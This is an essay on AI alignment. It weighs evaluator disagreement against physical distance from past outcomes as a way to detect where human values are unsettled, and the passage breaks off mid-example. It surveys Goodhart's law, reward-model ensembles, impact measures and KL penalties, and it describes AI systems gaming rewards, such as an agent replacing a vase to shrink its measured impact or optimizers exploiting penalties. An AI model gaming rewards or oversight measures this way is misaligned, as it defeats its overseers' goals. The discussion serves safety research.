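# Evaluator disagreement as a measure of where human values are unsettled

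## Why the familiarity of an outcome matters

Evaluator disagreement is the degree to which evaluators give different scores or rankings to the same outcome. The evaluators can be people, models trained on people's judgments, or language models acting as judges. An outcome can be anything people might judge, from a chatbot's reply to a state of the whole world. A system that searches hard for high-scoring outcomes tends to arrive at unusual ones, and human values may not settle how good those are. One proposal in AI safety is to identify such outcomes by how much evaluators disagree about them. The more obvious alternative is to check how little they resemble anything that has happened before.

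### Proxies under pressure

People can't fully specify what they want to a machine, so they give it a proxy, a measurable quantity that has so far correlated with the real goal, as test scores correlate with learning. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that such statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four ways this happens, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restates them more formally. The relevant one here is extremal Goodhart, in which pushing a proxy to an extreme leads to conditions very unlike those in which people saw the proxy and the goal rise together. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 meters because of a pituitary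 disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

Ordinary measurement error is a milder problem than extremal Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, the top-scoring option will usually turn out worse than its score suggests, but it still has the highest expected value. Under extremal Goodhart, it can be a bad choice. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with many points plotted with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical. The two are correlated, both average zero, and no point can lie outside a circle of radius r around the center. If we draw a few points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy, it will probably do well on the goal too, and more draws at first improve both. But as the number of draws grows without limit, the winner approaches the circle's rightmost point, (r, 0), where the goal is only average. At that extreme, the circle's boundary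 determines the winner and the correlation hardly matters.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why a proxy can break down like this. Someone may have fitted an overly simple model to a narrow range of cases, like a straight line drawn through a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change past some threshold a, so that the goal equals the proxy plus x below a and the proxy plus y above it. Observations from below the threshold then give no information about y, however many there are.

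Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes an AI that has seen records of surgeons cutting out tumors, each with a score for how few cancerous cells remained. It can now use a scalpel, use a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. With the scalpel, it can do little better than the surgeons it imitates. The laser removes more of the cancer, and the acid removes all of it. Neither method resembles anything in the records, so an AI that stays close to past practice would use neither, while one that maximizes the score would choose the acid. Armstrong suggests raising the score while preserving other features that have accompanied successful operations, such as patients surviving, living on for years, thanking the surgeon, and paying more tax. This rules out the acid, but the AI would also preserve unwelcome features that accompany success, such as the dementia that comes with a longer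 life, until people tell it which features to drop.

Still, no surgeon would hesitate between the laser and the acid. Both are new, but everyone agrees on which is better. Physical novelty is evidently separate from doubt about value, which is why measuring the doubt directly is appealing.

### Where moral outlooks part ways

Calling something a proxy assumes that there is a true goal it can miss. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, argued that the goal itself can also stop being well defined. He cites happiness surveys in which Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they report how meaningful their lives are. In most comparisons these things go together, so one word can cover them all. A child learns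 the word from clear cases (the rich man with a loving family is happy, the prisoner in chronic pain is not), which leave open how much weight each ingredient gets. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts and never find out. In Alexander's illustration, both say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but one puts Finland ahead of Costa Rica by 5 to 4, and the other puts Costa Rica ahead by 5 to 4.5.

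Alexander thinks morality has the same structure, with worse consequences. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who reasons from rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, since an outlook that failed on such cases would never have seemed plausible. But if they took their principles to the limit, the utilitarian would fill the universe with drugged rats in bliss and the believer would fill it with hymns. The person with the world's strongest grip still has a strong arm, whereas the utilitarian's best world is an abomination to the believer. Because moral outlooks diverge so much further, Alexander compares them to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail lines, which all follow one route between Balboa Park and West Oakland but then split, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. The same conflict can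 arise within one person, since someone whose morality combined all these outlooks will find both extreme worlds repugnant.

Disagreement between evaluators could mark where familiar outcomes end. One could take several outlooks, or several models of what people value, check that they agree on everyday cases, and treat the first wide divergence as the limit of the familiar. This doesn't require deciding beforehand which physical features of the world matter. A commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* turned this idea into a decision rule: collect a set of utility functions (formulas that assign a value to every outcome), scale them so that they roughly agree on familiar cases, and choose the action whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. If staying with familiar outcomes is always an option, the rule should never choose an action that is much worse than that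 option under any function in the set, but this protects only the values that someone thought to include.

The strength of the argument is uncertain, because most of its support consists of examples. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, connects it to extremal Goodhart: two value systems may be correlated over the limited range of outcomes that anyone has searched, but uncorrelated over the far larger range open to a powerful optimizer. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They have a great deal in common, but at the limit classical utilitarians seek universal bliss and negative utilitarians seek an empty universe. Carlsmith grants that the argument is not airtight, since it doesn't explain when and why the correlation fails.

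*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, offers a partial explanation. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ends want the same means. Someone who equates wellbeing with pleasure and someone who equates it with satisfied preferences will both welcome better health, though neither values it for its own sake. Once everyone has plenty of these means, only the ends are left to improve, and the two disagree about those. A life optimized for pleasure might resemble undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* describes a similar split in population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the ideal future might contain vast numbers of beings at a comparatively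 low level of welfare, and a small, very happy population would miss almost all the value. On some rival views, the opposite could be true.

Even if we accept the argument in full, it shows only that extreme outcomes lead to disagreement. To use disagreement as a marker, we must also be able to infer extremity from it. But people disagree about ordinary things too, and they sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to their values, such as the social penalties for voicing unusual moral views that Forethought points to. Alexander also restricts the problem to people who, like him, think that morality depends on human conceptions of it. For someone who believes in moral facts independent of opinion, disagreement may show only that somebody is mistaken. Disagreement is therefore at most evidence that a comparison is not settled, where "settled" means that every acceptable reading of human values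 leads to the same verdict on it.

### Reward models and ensembles

An optimizer may consider millions of candidates, far too many for people to judge one by one, so developers train a stand-in. A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to give an outcome a score. For chatbots the judgments are usually comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind this method, set out the usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

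P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

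The chatbot is then trained to maximize the fitted score, which is only a proxy for quality. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on the original comparisons does not guarantee accuracy on the answers that optimization leads to, because such answers may have been rare or absent when people did the judging. Experiments on over-optimization support this, showing that the learned score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

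An ensemble is a way to get a warning. It consists of several models trained for the same task, whose members may differ only in the random numbers that start their training or in which resampled version of the data each one gets. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, uses the standard formulas. With K reward models that give an outcome the scores r₁ to r_K, the ensemble's score is their mean, r̄, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

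u = √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / (K − 1) )

Alexander's example of the child explains why this might work. When the training comparisons determine an answer, the members reach it from any starting point, but otherwise their scores vary with the accidents of training. Two members could also rank everything identically and still give very different scores, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't affect the comparisons. The training procedure in *RewardUQ* therefore pulls every member's scores toward zero.

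### Too little data, or people who differ

The spread of an ensemble's predictions is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more is collected. More data doesn't remove disagreement among evaluators. If 600 out of 1,000 people prefer A to B, asking another 10,000 will make the 60% estimate more precise but won't move it toward 100%. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, a category that also includes noise in the labels.

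An ensemble can miss this variation completely. In the formula above, a 60% preference corresponds to a score lead of about 0.4. Given enough comparisons, every member will arrive at that same lead, so the members will agree almost exactly on a question that divides people three to two. The formula also cannot distinguish a population of undecided people from one split into two firm camps, because it assumes that all judges share one set of preferences. Liu and colleagues list this assumption among the method's main statistical difficulties.

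*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) computes the two quantities side by side. It takes one standard deviation across an ensemble of networks that estimate an action's long-run value and another across annotators' ratings of that action, then lowers the reward when either is high. The three annotators are simulated, so the experiments cannot show how real people disagree. The method also depends on the assumption that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a function that rises with both standard deviations. An error shared by every network and every annotator would violate that assumption.

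Photographs of faces are a more concrete example, though they test perception rather than values. In the FER+ collection, up to ten people labeled each face with an emotion. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) gives each image an aleatoric score and an epistemic score. The aleatoric score tends to be high for faces that people label differently, and the system defers on these. Inputs unlike the training data get a high epistemic score, and the system rejects them. The separation is imperfect, because the epistemic score also correlates with human disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.66 for the aleatoric score.

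*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) used the same collection to compare human votes on 3,572 test faces with the labels from eight image classifiers. On 33.5% of the faces, all eight classifiers gave the same label while people disagreed, and on 5.2% people were unanimous while the classifiers disagreed. Among the faces where the classifiers were unanimous, people disagreed on 59%. This is a strict test, because a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement. The training may also have contributed to the result, because the classifiers learned only from the majority label for each face. But a reward model that learns from one verdict per comparison has much the same limitation.

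### Two measures of familiarity

An outcome's familiarity could be measured by its distance from past outcomes, under some description of them, or by disagreement among evaluators, meaning how widely their scores or rankings of it differ.

Wind gauges are an everyday example of why distance from familiar conditions matters. Manheim and Garrabrant note that they may read too low when the wind exceeds their design range. Anyone who knows the range can distrust a reading near the top of it, whereas checking a second gauge of the same make wouldn't help, since it would read low too. Comparing Finland and Costa Rica shows why disagreement also matters. Both countries are familiar, yet two people who agree on nearly every other question about happiness will still rank them in opposite orders. A disagreement measure would flag that comparison even though a distance measure would treat it as ordinary.

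## What it means for values to be settled

Finland and Costa Rica are hard to rank by happiness because there is more than one acceptable way to weigh its components. To define "settled" exactly, let U be the set of acceptable value functions, each of which scores outcomes by one defensible reading of what people value. Outcome x is settled as better than outcome y when u(x) is greater than u(y) for every u in U. If some functions score x higher and others score y higher, the comparison is unsettled.

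Suppose pleasure, satisfied preferences and achievement are the three acceptable measures of how well a world is going. We want to compare today's world, the same world without malaria, and a world where everyone lies in permanent drugged bliss.

| Value function | Today | No malaria | Permanent bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Satisfied preferences | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Achievement | 5 | 6 | 1 |

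The world without malaria is settled as better than today's. How permanent bliss compares with either of these worlds is unsettled, because it comes first on pleasure and last on everything else. Permanent bliss and today's world aren't equally good, even though both have an average score of 5. If they were, any slight improvement to permanent bliss would make it the better world. But adding half a point to each of its scores gives 10.5, 4.5 and 1.5, which still leaves the comparison unsettled. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling all the pleasure scores moves permanent bliss ahead of today's world on average without changing any function's ranking.

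"Settled" describes pairs of outcomes, so the spread of scores for a single outcome can mislead. Scores for permanent bliss vary widely, yet the slightly improved version is settled as better than the original. If a world without tuberculosis scored 7, 6 and 6, its spread would be as narrow as that of the world without malaria, but neither world would be settled as better than the other.

Joshua Gert proposed giving each item a range of reasonable preference strengths, and calling x better than y when the bottom of x's range lies above the top of y's. In *Value Relations*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2008) shows that no choice of ranges makes this rule work in every case. In his example, neither a trip to Australia nor a trip to South Africa is better than the other, and adding $100 to either one doesn't change that, though each trip is clearly better with the $100 than without it.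 On Gert's rule, each improved trip's range must then lie wholly above the range of its plain version. But the improved version of whichever plain trip has the range that reaches higher must also lie wholly above the other plain trip's range, so it counts as better than that trip, which contradicts the example. Rabinowicz instead considers whole preference orderings, and calls x better than y when every permissible ordering ranks x above y. An ensemble's standard deviation has the same weakness as Gert's ranges because it is calculated for each outcome separately, so two outcomes can have overlapping error bars even if every model in the ensemble ranks them the same way.

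### Preferences with gaps

Economists would call this definition a model of incomplete preferences. Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a rational agent given any two options prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object that such a theory offers no guidance to people who find two goods incommensurable, although such people are common. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that much of the theory holds without this assumption. If someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, then under a technical condition on the prizes, a set of utility functions represents them. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when the functions unanimously give it at least as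 high an expected utility.

The set is not completely unique, because we can rescale any function in it, or add a weighted average of functions already there, without changing any verdict. Adding an evaluator who averages the views of two others therefore can't unsettle anything that was settled.

The economist Truman Bewley had already built a similar theory for beliefs in *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), which first circulated in 1986. The title refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley's agent has one utility function but many probability distributions, and prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility under all of them. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian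 Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that inertia keeps a series of choices consistent. Without it, a traveler could swap the trip to Australia plus $100 for the trip to South Africa, then swap that for the plain trip to Australia, and end up $100 poorer even though neither swap was for something clearly worse. With inertia, the traveler refuses the first swap.

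The same paper points out a gap in the rule. If several options beat the status quo but none beats the others, inertia doesn't help choose among them. Ending malaria and ending tuberculosis are such a pair in the example above.

A gamble can be settled as an improvement even when none of its possible outcomes is. Suppose two value functions both score the status quo 5. The first scores option A 9 and option B 2, while the second scores A 2 and B 9. Neither option is settled as better than the status quo. But a coin toss between them has an expected score of 5.5 under both functions, so the toss is settled as an improvement. Once the coin lands, the functions disagree about whether the result is better than the status quo. An optimizer that accepts every gamble settled as an improvement can therefore end up in the unsettled outcomes that the definition was supposed to identify. To prevent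 this, it would have to check the possible results of a gamble as well as its expected value.

A worst-case rule, by contrast, always produces a ranking. The lowest scores in the table are 5 for today's world, 6 for the world without malaria and 1 for permanent bliss, so the rule ranks permanent bliss below today's world. Unanimity does not rank those two worlds, so only inertia keeps us in today's world, and it would also keep us in permanent bliss if we already lived there.

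Supervaluationists in the philosophy of language apply the same structure to vague words. They hold that a statement is true when it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise. A man 1.8 meters tall counts as tall on some of these ways and not on others, so "he is tall" is neither true nor false, but "he is either tall or not tall" is true on every one. Similarly, every function in the table ranks either today's world or permanent bliss above the other, so it is settled that one of them is better, but not which.

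The comparison also shows a weakness in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that borderline cases tend to have blurred borders of their own. Twilight lies between day and night, but it's also unclear when twilight begins. The border of U is blurred in the same way. If we admit a function that values only paperclips, hardly anything is settled, and if we admit just one function, everything is. The definition therefore depends on a prior judgment about which readings of human values are acceptable.

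### Three sources of disagreement

Evaluators may disagree about a comparison because there is no fact about what people value in that case, because there is a fact they don't know, or because they hold firm views that conflict. In terms of U, when there is no fact, even one person's acceptable value functions diverge. When firm views conflict, each person's functions agree with one another, and the divergence appears only when we pool everyone's. When evaluators don't know the fact, their values need not diverge at all.

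A medical choice with missing facts is the clearest case of ignorance. Suppose a patient with a small tumor must choose between surgery and monitoring. She wants to live as long as possible, and her doctors disagree only because nobody knows how fast the tumor is growing. A test that measured its growth could end the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls something a relative borderline case when only our present means of inquiry leave it open. For example, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Rabinowicz sets ignorance aside by assuming that the person comparing two items is familiar with both, since without that familiarity it might be rational to have no preference. But even with complete information, the patient might still find the choice open if she also cared about avoiding pain and surgery would give her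 an extra year of life with a lot of pain.

Now suppose that a machine scans a person, destroying the body, and starts up an exact digital copy. It is hard to say whether the person has survived or died, because bodies, memories and personalities have always come together and nobody has had to decide which of them matters. We could know everything about how the machine works and still not know whether the person survived. If no possible inquiry would settle the question, it is an absolute borderline case, meaning that the question itself is incomplete. Someone who believes in souls would disagree and say that there is an answer, but the scan can't reveal it.

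Although some people are torn about abortion, many on both sides agree about the biology and hold firm views that they would repeat tomorrow. Their disagreement looks like a conflict between settled views, though that classification is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the question of when a fertilized egg becomes a person among its absolute borderline cases, but people who believe that personhood begins at conception think the question has an answer that their opponents have missed.

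The disagreement score could be the same in all three cases, although they call for different responses. The doctors need a test, and people who disagree about abortion need a fair procedure for living together. In the case of copying, people need to decide how to extend their idea of survival to a case it wasn't meant to cover. Asking again can help tell the cases apart. If the doctors agree after the test, they were missing a fact. If people give the same conflicting answers however we phrase the question, their views are firm. If one person's answer about copying changes when we mention the destroyed body, that person has no firm view. This alone doesn't show that there is no fact, because ignorance can also make people waver.

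### Whether true values exist

Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is often no fact about what a person wants. People are physical systems, and nothing in the brain stores a number for every state of the universe. To infer what someone wants, an observer must decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to new situations. Even in ordinary speech, people use several models of what they want. When Steiner reports liking dancing, the remark relies on a model that divides life into activities that each take up part of a day, while liking the taste of sugar relies on a model of momentary sensations. Two models might predict all of a person's behavior equally well and assign the same preferences in everyday life, yet assign completely different ones in some unfamiliar situation.

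On this view, each model of a person's preferences has a domain of validity, much as Newtonian mechanics works at low speeds and fails near the speed of light, so choosing among the models isn't a matter of finding the correct one. In practice, Steiner suggests treating the domain as the region where many reasonable models broadly agree, and trusting them less as they diverge. Steiner also restates Goodhart's law without referring to true values. In this version, optimizing hard for one model makes it diverge from other models that are just as reasonable. Steiner holds that the notion of human preference breaks down where the models diverge, and regards that as a bad outcome in its own right. He denies that this region contains a perfect world that only one of the models can recognize.

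Steiner imagines using ten models of someone's taste to search for the best possible meal. Nine rate a certain dish 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an optimizer that maximized the average would serve the dish. Steiner wants a rule that gives more weight to the pessimistic models. But he accepts that if exactly one model were correct and we didn't know which, we should update on the evidence and average the models' ratings, weighted by each model's probability. The case for distrusting an option just because the models disagree about it therefore depends on whether there is a single truth about what we value.

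Many people think that exactly one function in U is correct, and that disagreement reflects ignorance of it. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, say the same about vague words. They think there is a last day of childhood, but we can't know which day it is. This view has some appeal when applied to values. The choices on Steiner's list show that values are hard to infer, but not that there are none to find. Calling a question unanswerable can also end an inquiry too early. For example, anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though we might think there is no definite place.

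On the other side, Steiner suspects that our feelings about copying a person could depend on the order in which we read certain books. If so, the same person might reach different conclusions after thinking longer, depending on the route their thinking took. Someone who believes in true values would have to say which route was right, and the person's present values might not determine that. I don't think either side has a decisive argument.

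The definition of "settled" works on both views, but U means something different on each. For Steiner, U contains readings that are all acceptable, and more evidence might not narrow them to one. For someone who believes in true values, U contains the candidates that nobody has yet ruled out, and enough evidence would in principle reduce them to one.

Stuart Armstrong, who gave the example of an AI surgeon choosing between a laser and acid, agrees with Steiner that human preferences are underdefined, but still hopes to combine a person's partial preferences into a single utility function. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) discusses a race of beings created to enjoy slavery. Our idea of slavery has many connotations, including that slaves are unwilling. When those connotations no longer hold together, some preferences survive, since we still wouldn't want to be slaves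 ourselves. Others give no clear guidance. Freeing the willing slaves seems pointless, and it's unclear whether we should change what they want. Armstrong concludes that it would be better not to create them, and proposes automatically penalizing situations where a strong preference loses its connotations.

### The argument, and whether to stay where values are settled

The case for measuring familiarity by disagreement can now be stated as an argument with four premises.

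1. Optimization should stay where values are settled.
2. Where values are unsettled, evaluators disagree.
3. Where evaluators disagree, values are unsettled.
4. Physical distance from past outcomes tracks neither disagreement nor unsettled values.

The conclusion is that an optimizer should measure familiarity by disagreement. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that evaluators disagree exactly where values are unsettled. Premise 2 would be false if all evaluators shared a mistake, premise 3 if evaluators sometimes disagreed for other reasons, and premise 4 if a distance measure reliably predicted disagreement. Premise 1 concerns what an optimizer ought to do, which doesn't depend on how well we can measure anything.

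The obvious objection to premise 1 is that every option is new in a changing world. We want AI systems to invent things, and their decisions may determine which of two new technologies spreads when both would change the world in unprecedented ways. Keeping the status quo may not be possible either, because it changes while we wait. One could always allow inaction as a fallback, but then the system couldn't safely run an electric grid or drive a car, where doing nothing is dangerous.

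Part of this objection rests on confusing new outcomes with unsettled ones. A world without malaria would be new, but it is settled that it would be better than today's. Premise 1 allows outcomes that acceptable value functions agree about, however new they are. This does not answer the objection in cases where every available option is unsettled relative to the others.

Steiner and Armstrong reply that people also have preferences about how to extend their preferences, which they call meta-preferences. Steiner likes both dancing and sugar, and nothing specifies an exact rate of exchange between them. But Steiner finds it obvious that staying at home forever eating sugar is the wrong way to combine them. Similarly, if an AI resolved every evenly balanced moral question in whichever way produced more paperclips, each answer might be defensible, but we would still object to how the AI chose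 them.

Formally, a meta-preference can remove functions from U. If people reject any extension of their values that counts pleasure alone, the pleasure row disappears from the table. Permanent bliss is then settled as worse than today's world, scoring 4 against 5 on one remaining function and 1 against 5 on the other. People can also have meta-preferences that favor change. Armstrong points out that the old web of connotations around sexuality has broken down, and that people who wanted to respect their own reflection could accept the result.

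These higher-order preferences can themselves conflict, and what a system learns about them may depend on where it started. Armstrong has also argued that, for some future situations, we currently have no standard for telling whether an AI is informing people or pressuring them. An AI that followed our current values could then lead us to new preferences by methods we'd later regard as manipulation.

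Some readers of *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* worried that favoring the status quo would be arbitrary. One reversed the starting point and asked whether we should change the willing servants if they already existed. Armstrong replied that we might leave them as they are and still prefer that nobody had created them. Another reader thought the penalty followed from ordinary caution. If an optimizer overestimates an outcome, it will probably bring it about, but if it underestimates a good one, it only misses an opportunity, so it should guess low when in doubt. This also gives people who believe in true values a reason to be careful, though that reason weakens as they learn more.

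Premise 1 is most plausible as a default of this kind. A strict ban on unsettled outcomes would block any change that even one acceptable value function rejects, so adding functions to U could only reduce the number of permitted changes. Armstrong's penalty applies only initially, and other preferences and meta-preferences can outweigh it. When every option is unsettled, a ban rules them all out, but an optimizer that uses a penalty can still compare the size of each option's penalty.

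## Distance from past states compared with disagreement about value

To penalize unsettled outcomes, an optimizer has to recognize them. If physical distance from past outcomes reliably predicted where values are unsettled, the optimizer could use that distance and wouldn't need evaluators. According to Premise 4, distance doesn't predict this reliably. To test the premise, we first have to decide how to measure the distance between two states of the world, which is difficult.

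### Every distance needs a description

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a powerful AI designed to pursue a goal without changing much else. The AI maximizes u − μR, where u scores the goal, R measures how much the world differs from one where the AI was never successfully switched on, and μ sets the weight given to that difference. But every act rearranges particles, and the differences grow with time, so even a spam filter eventually makes the world completely different in its physical details.

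Their remedy is to describe each world by a long list of variables and ignore everything else. They suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, plus millions or billions more. If V is one possible set of values for all of these, R is the largest change in any V's probability:

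R = max over V of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

Someone still has to choose the variables. The AI's own electricity use can't be one of them, because it would change even if the AI were harmless.

Restricting the list to large objects doesn't avoid the choice. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift significantly within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass. Calling it trivial seems absurd only because we care more about people than about orbits.

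Other proposals count lost options. Relative reachability measures how quickly the AI could still get to each possible state and averages the losses compared with a baseline. The average gives every state equal weight, so describing part of the world in finer detail makes that part count for more. Attainable utility instead uses a set of reward functions and adds up how much an action changes the best score the AI could achieve on each.

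This measure resembles consulting several evaluators, but it doesn't track whether they agree. In the earlier example, today's world scores 5 on each of pleasure, satisfied preferences and achievement, and a world without malaria scores 6, 7 and 6. Adding up the changes and dividing by today's total gives an impact of 4/15, or 27%, even though all three scores rise. A world that scored 0 on everything would have an impact of 100%, again without any disagreement. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that such measures can't distinguish harmful changes from neutral or beneficial ones without some notion of value.

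The baseline matters too. Suppose an AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world where the AI never acted, so the vase broke, the AI can reduce its measured impact by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

The numbers a neural network computes just before its output can be used as a description of its input. A common measure on these internal features is the Mahalanobis distance from an input to the average of the nearest training class, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the training data vary a lot. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. When a dog image was paired with an image from a familiar class, the distance ranked the dog as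 stranger 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them.

Even when the network has learned useful features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. Li and colleagues improved the score by over 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions that best separated the familiar images from one particular collection of new ones. But directions that worked for one collection did worse on others. The best directions to keep therefore depended on which unfamiliar images would appear, which a designer doesn't know in advance.

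Estimating how common each kind of outcome is and calling the rare ones unfamiliar does not avoid the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this method fails even with a perfect estimate. Probability density is probability per unit of whatever we measure, so it changes when we describe the same things differently. Suppose that squares have sides between 0 and 1 meter, with every length equally likely. All the squares have the same density when we describe them by side length, but when we describe them by area, a square with a side of 0.1 meters has nine times the density of one with a side of 0.9 meters. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of description can give any point any density, so a detector that relies on density always depends on the description we choose.

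Developers of chatbots usually measure how far a policy has moved, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action or next word a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy P from a reference policy Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

with the sum running over everything the policy might do. It is zero for identical policies and large when P often does things that Q rarely does. Suppose the reference answers a yes-or-no question each way half the time. A new policy that always says yes has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, whether the question is about putting milk in tea or about stopping heart medication. A policy that always uses a spelling the reference chooses 1% of the time has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6, though hardly any reader would mind.

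KL divergence can also miss important differences between policies when it compares their actions rather than the states they reach. A slight turn of the steering wheel is a small change in action, but it may put the car in a ditch. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared penalties on differences in actions with penalties on differences in states. They tested both in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose control, and on a chatbot. Penalizing differences in states led to better true performance in all of these. In some, it was hard to tune the action penalty to prevent exploitation while still allowing improvement.

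A small KL divergence guarantees little about how a policy will behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in novel situations an agent can stay close to a model that imitates trusted people while doing things those people never would. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty and be no more useful than the model it started from. The reward models they measured did not seem to have errors of this kind, though future ones might.

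### Near or far, agreed or disputed

Once we choose a reasonable way to describe outcomes physically, an outcome can be close to past states or far from them, and evaluators can agree or disagree about its value.

| | Evaluators agree | Evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Near the past | A city repairs a bridge | A laboratory starts a program that may be conscious |
| Far from the past | A cure ends malaria | Everyone lives in permanent drugged bliss |

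Both measures would allow the city to repair its bridge and would flag permanent bliss, but they differ on the other two outcomes. Ending malaria would change how many children survive, where people live and what they go on to do, so the resulting world would be far from today's. A distance measure would penalize it, though hardly anyone doubts that it would be better.

Suppose a laboratory has run a program for months and then changes a few lines of code. According to some theories of consciousness, the new version can suffer. It runs on the same chips and draws the same power, so a measure of distance from past states would rate the change as small. Some people would consider starting a thousand copies a grave act, while others would consider it morally trivial.

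A distance measure would put the new program far from past states if the description of each state included the number of conscious beings. Someone would have to think of that variable beforehand and decide whether to count the program as conscious, which is what people are arguing about.

Ambiguous photographs are a more ordinary example of cases close to past data but disputed. Many images in ImageNet, a standard collection, show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were unusually uncertain about these images, even though they come from the same source as the training images. Ranking images by uncertainty separated the ambiguous ones from truly new kinds of image with a score of only about 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. This is a failure at detecting new kinds of image, but much less of a problem for finding disputed cases,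 because the ambiguous images are familiar and still have no single right answer.

The four examples show that distance can mislead in both directions, but not how often it does, so they don't fully support premise 4. Alexander argues that moral outlooks diverge at the extremes. This suggests that people will often disagree about outcomes far from past states, in which case distance would predict disagreement fairly well on average. In the experiment with photographs of faces, the score for unfamiliar images also tracked human disagreement. Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that distance and disagreement are unrelated.

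A weaker version is enough for the argument, though, because an optimizer doesn't pick outcomes at random. If it gets a high score for starting the program a million times and is penalized only for distance from past states, it has a strong incentive to start the program. The penalty would even favor this over curing malaria. A correlation that holds on average gives little protection against an optimizer that searches for exceptions, for the same reason that a proxy breaks down at its extreme.

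Evaluators can also agree that an outcome is bad. If distance is measured by displaced mass, a world without people belongs in the same cell of the table as the repaired bridge. Neither measure would flag that world, so the optimizer would have to rely on its scores to avoid it.

### How disagreement becomes a distance

So far the evaluators have been people or moral outlooks. When they are models fitted to data, their disagreement is itself a kind of distance. A small example shows why. Suppose we describe every outcome by two features, f = (f₁, f₂), and its reward is

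r = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

We give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Then we observe the rewards of 99 outcomes, all at (1, 0), and each observation has noise of variance 1.

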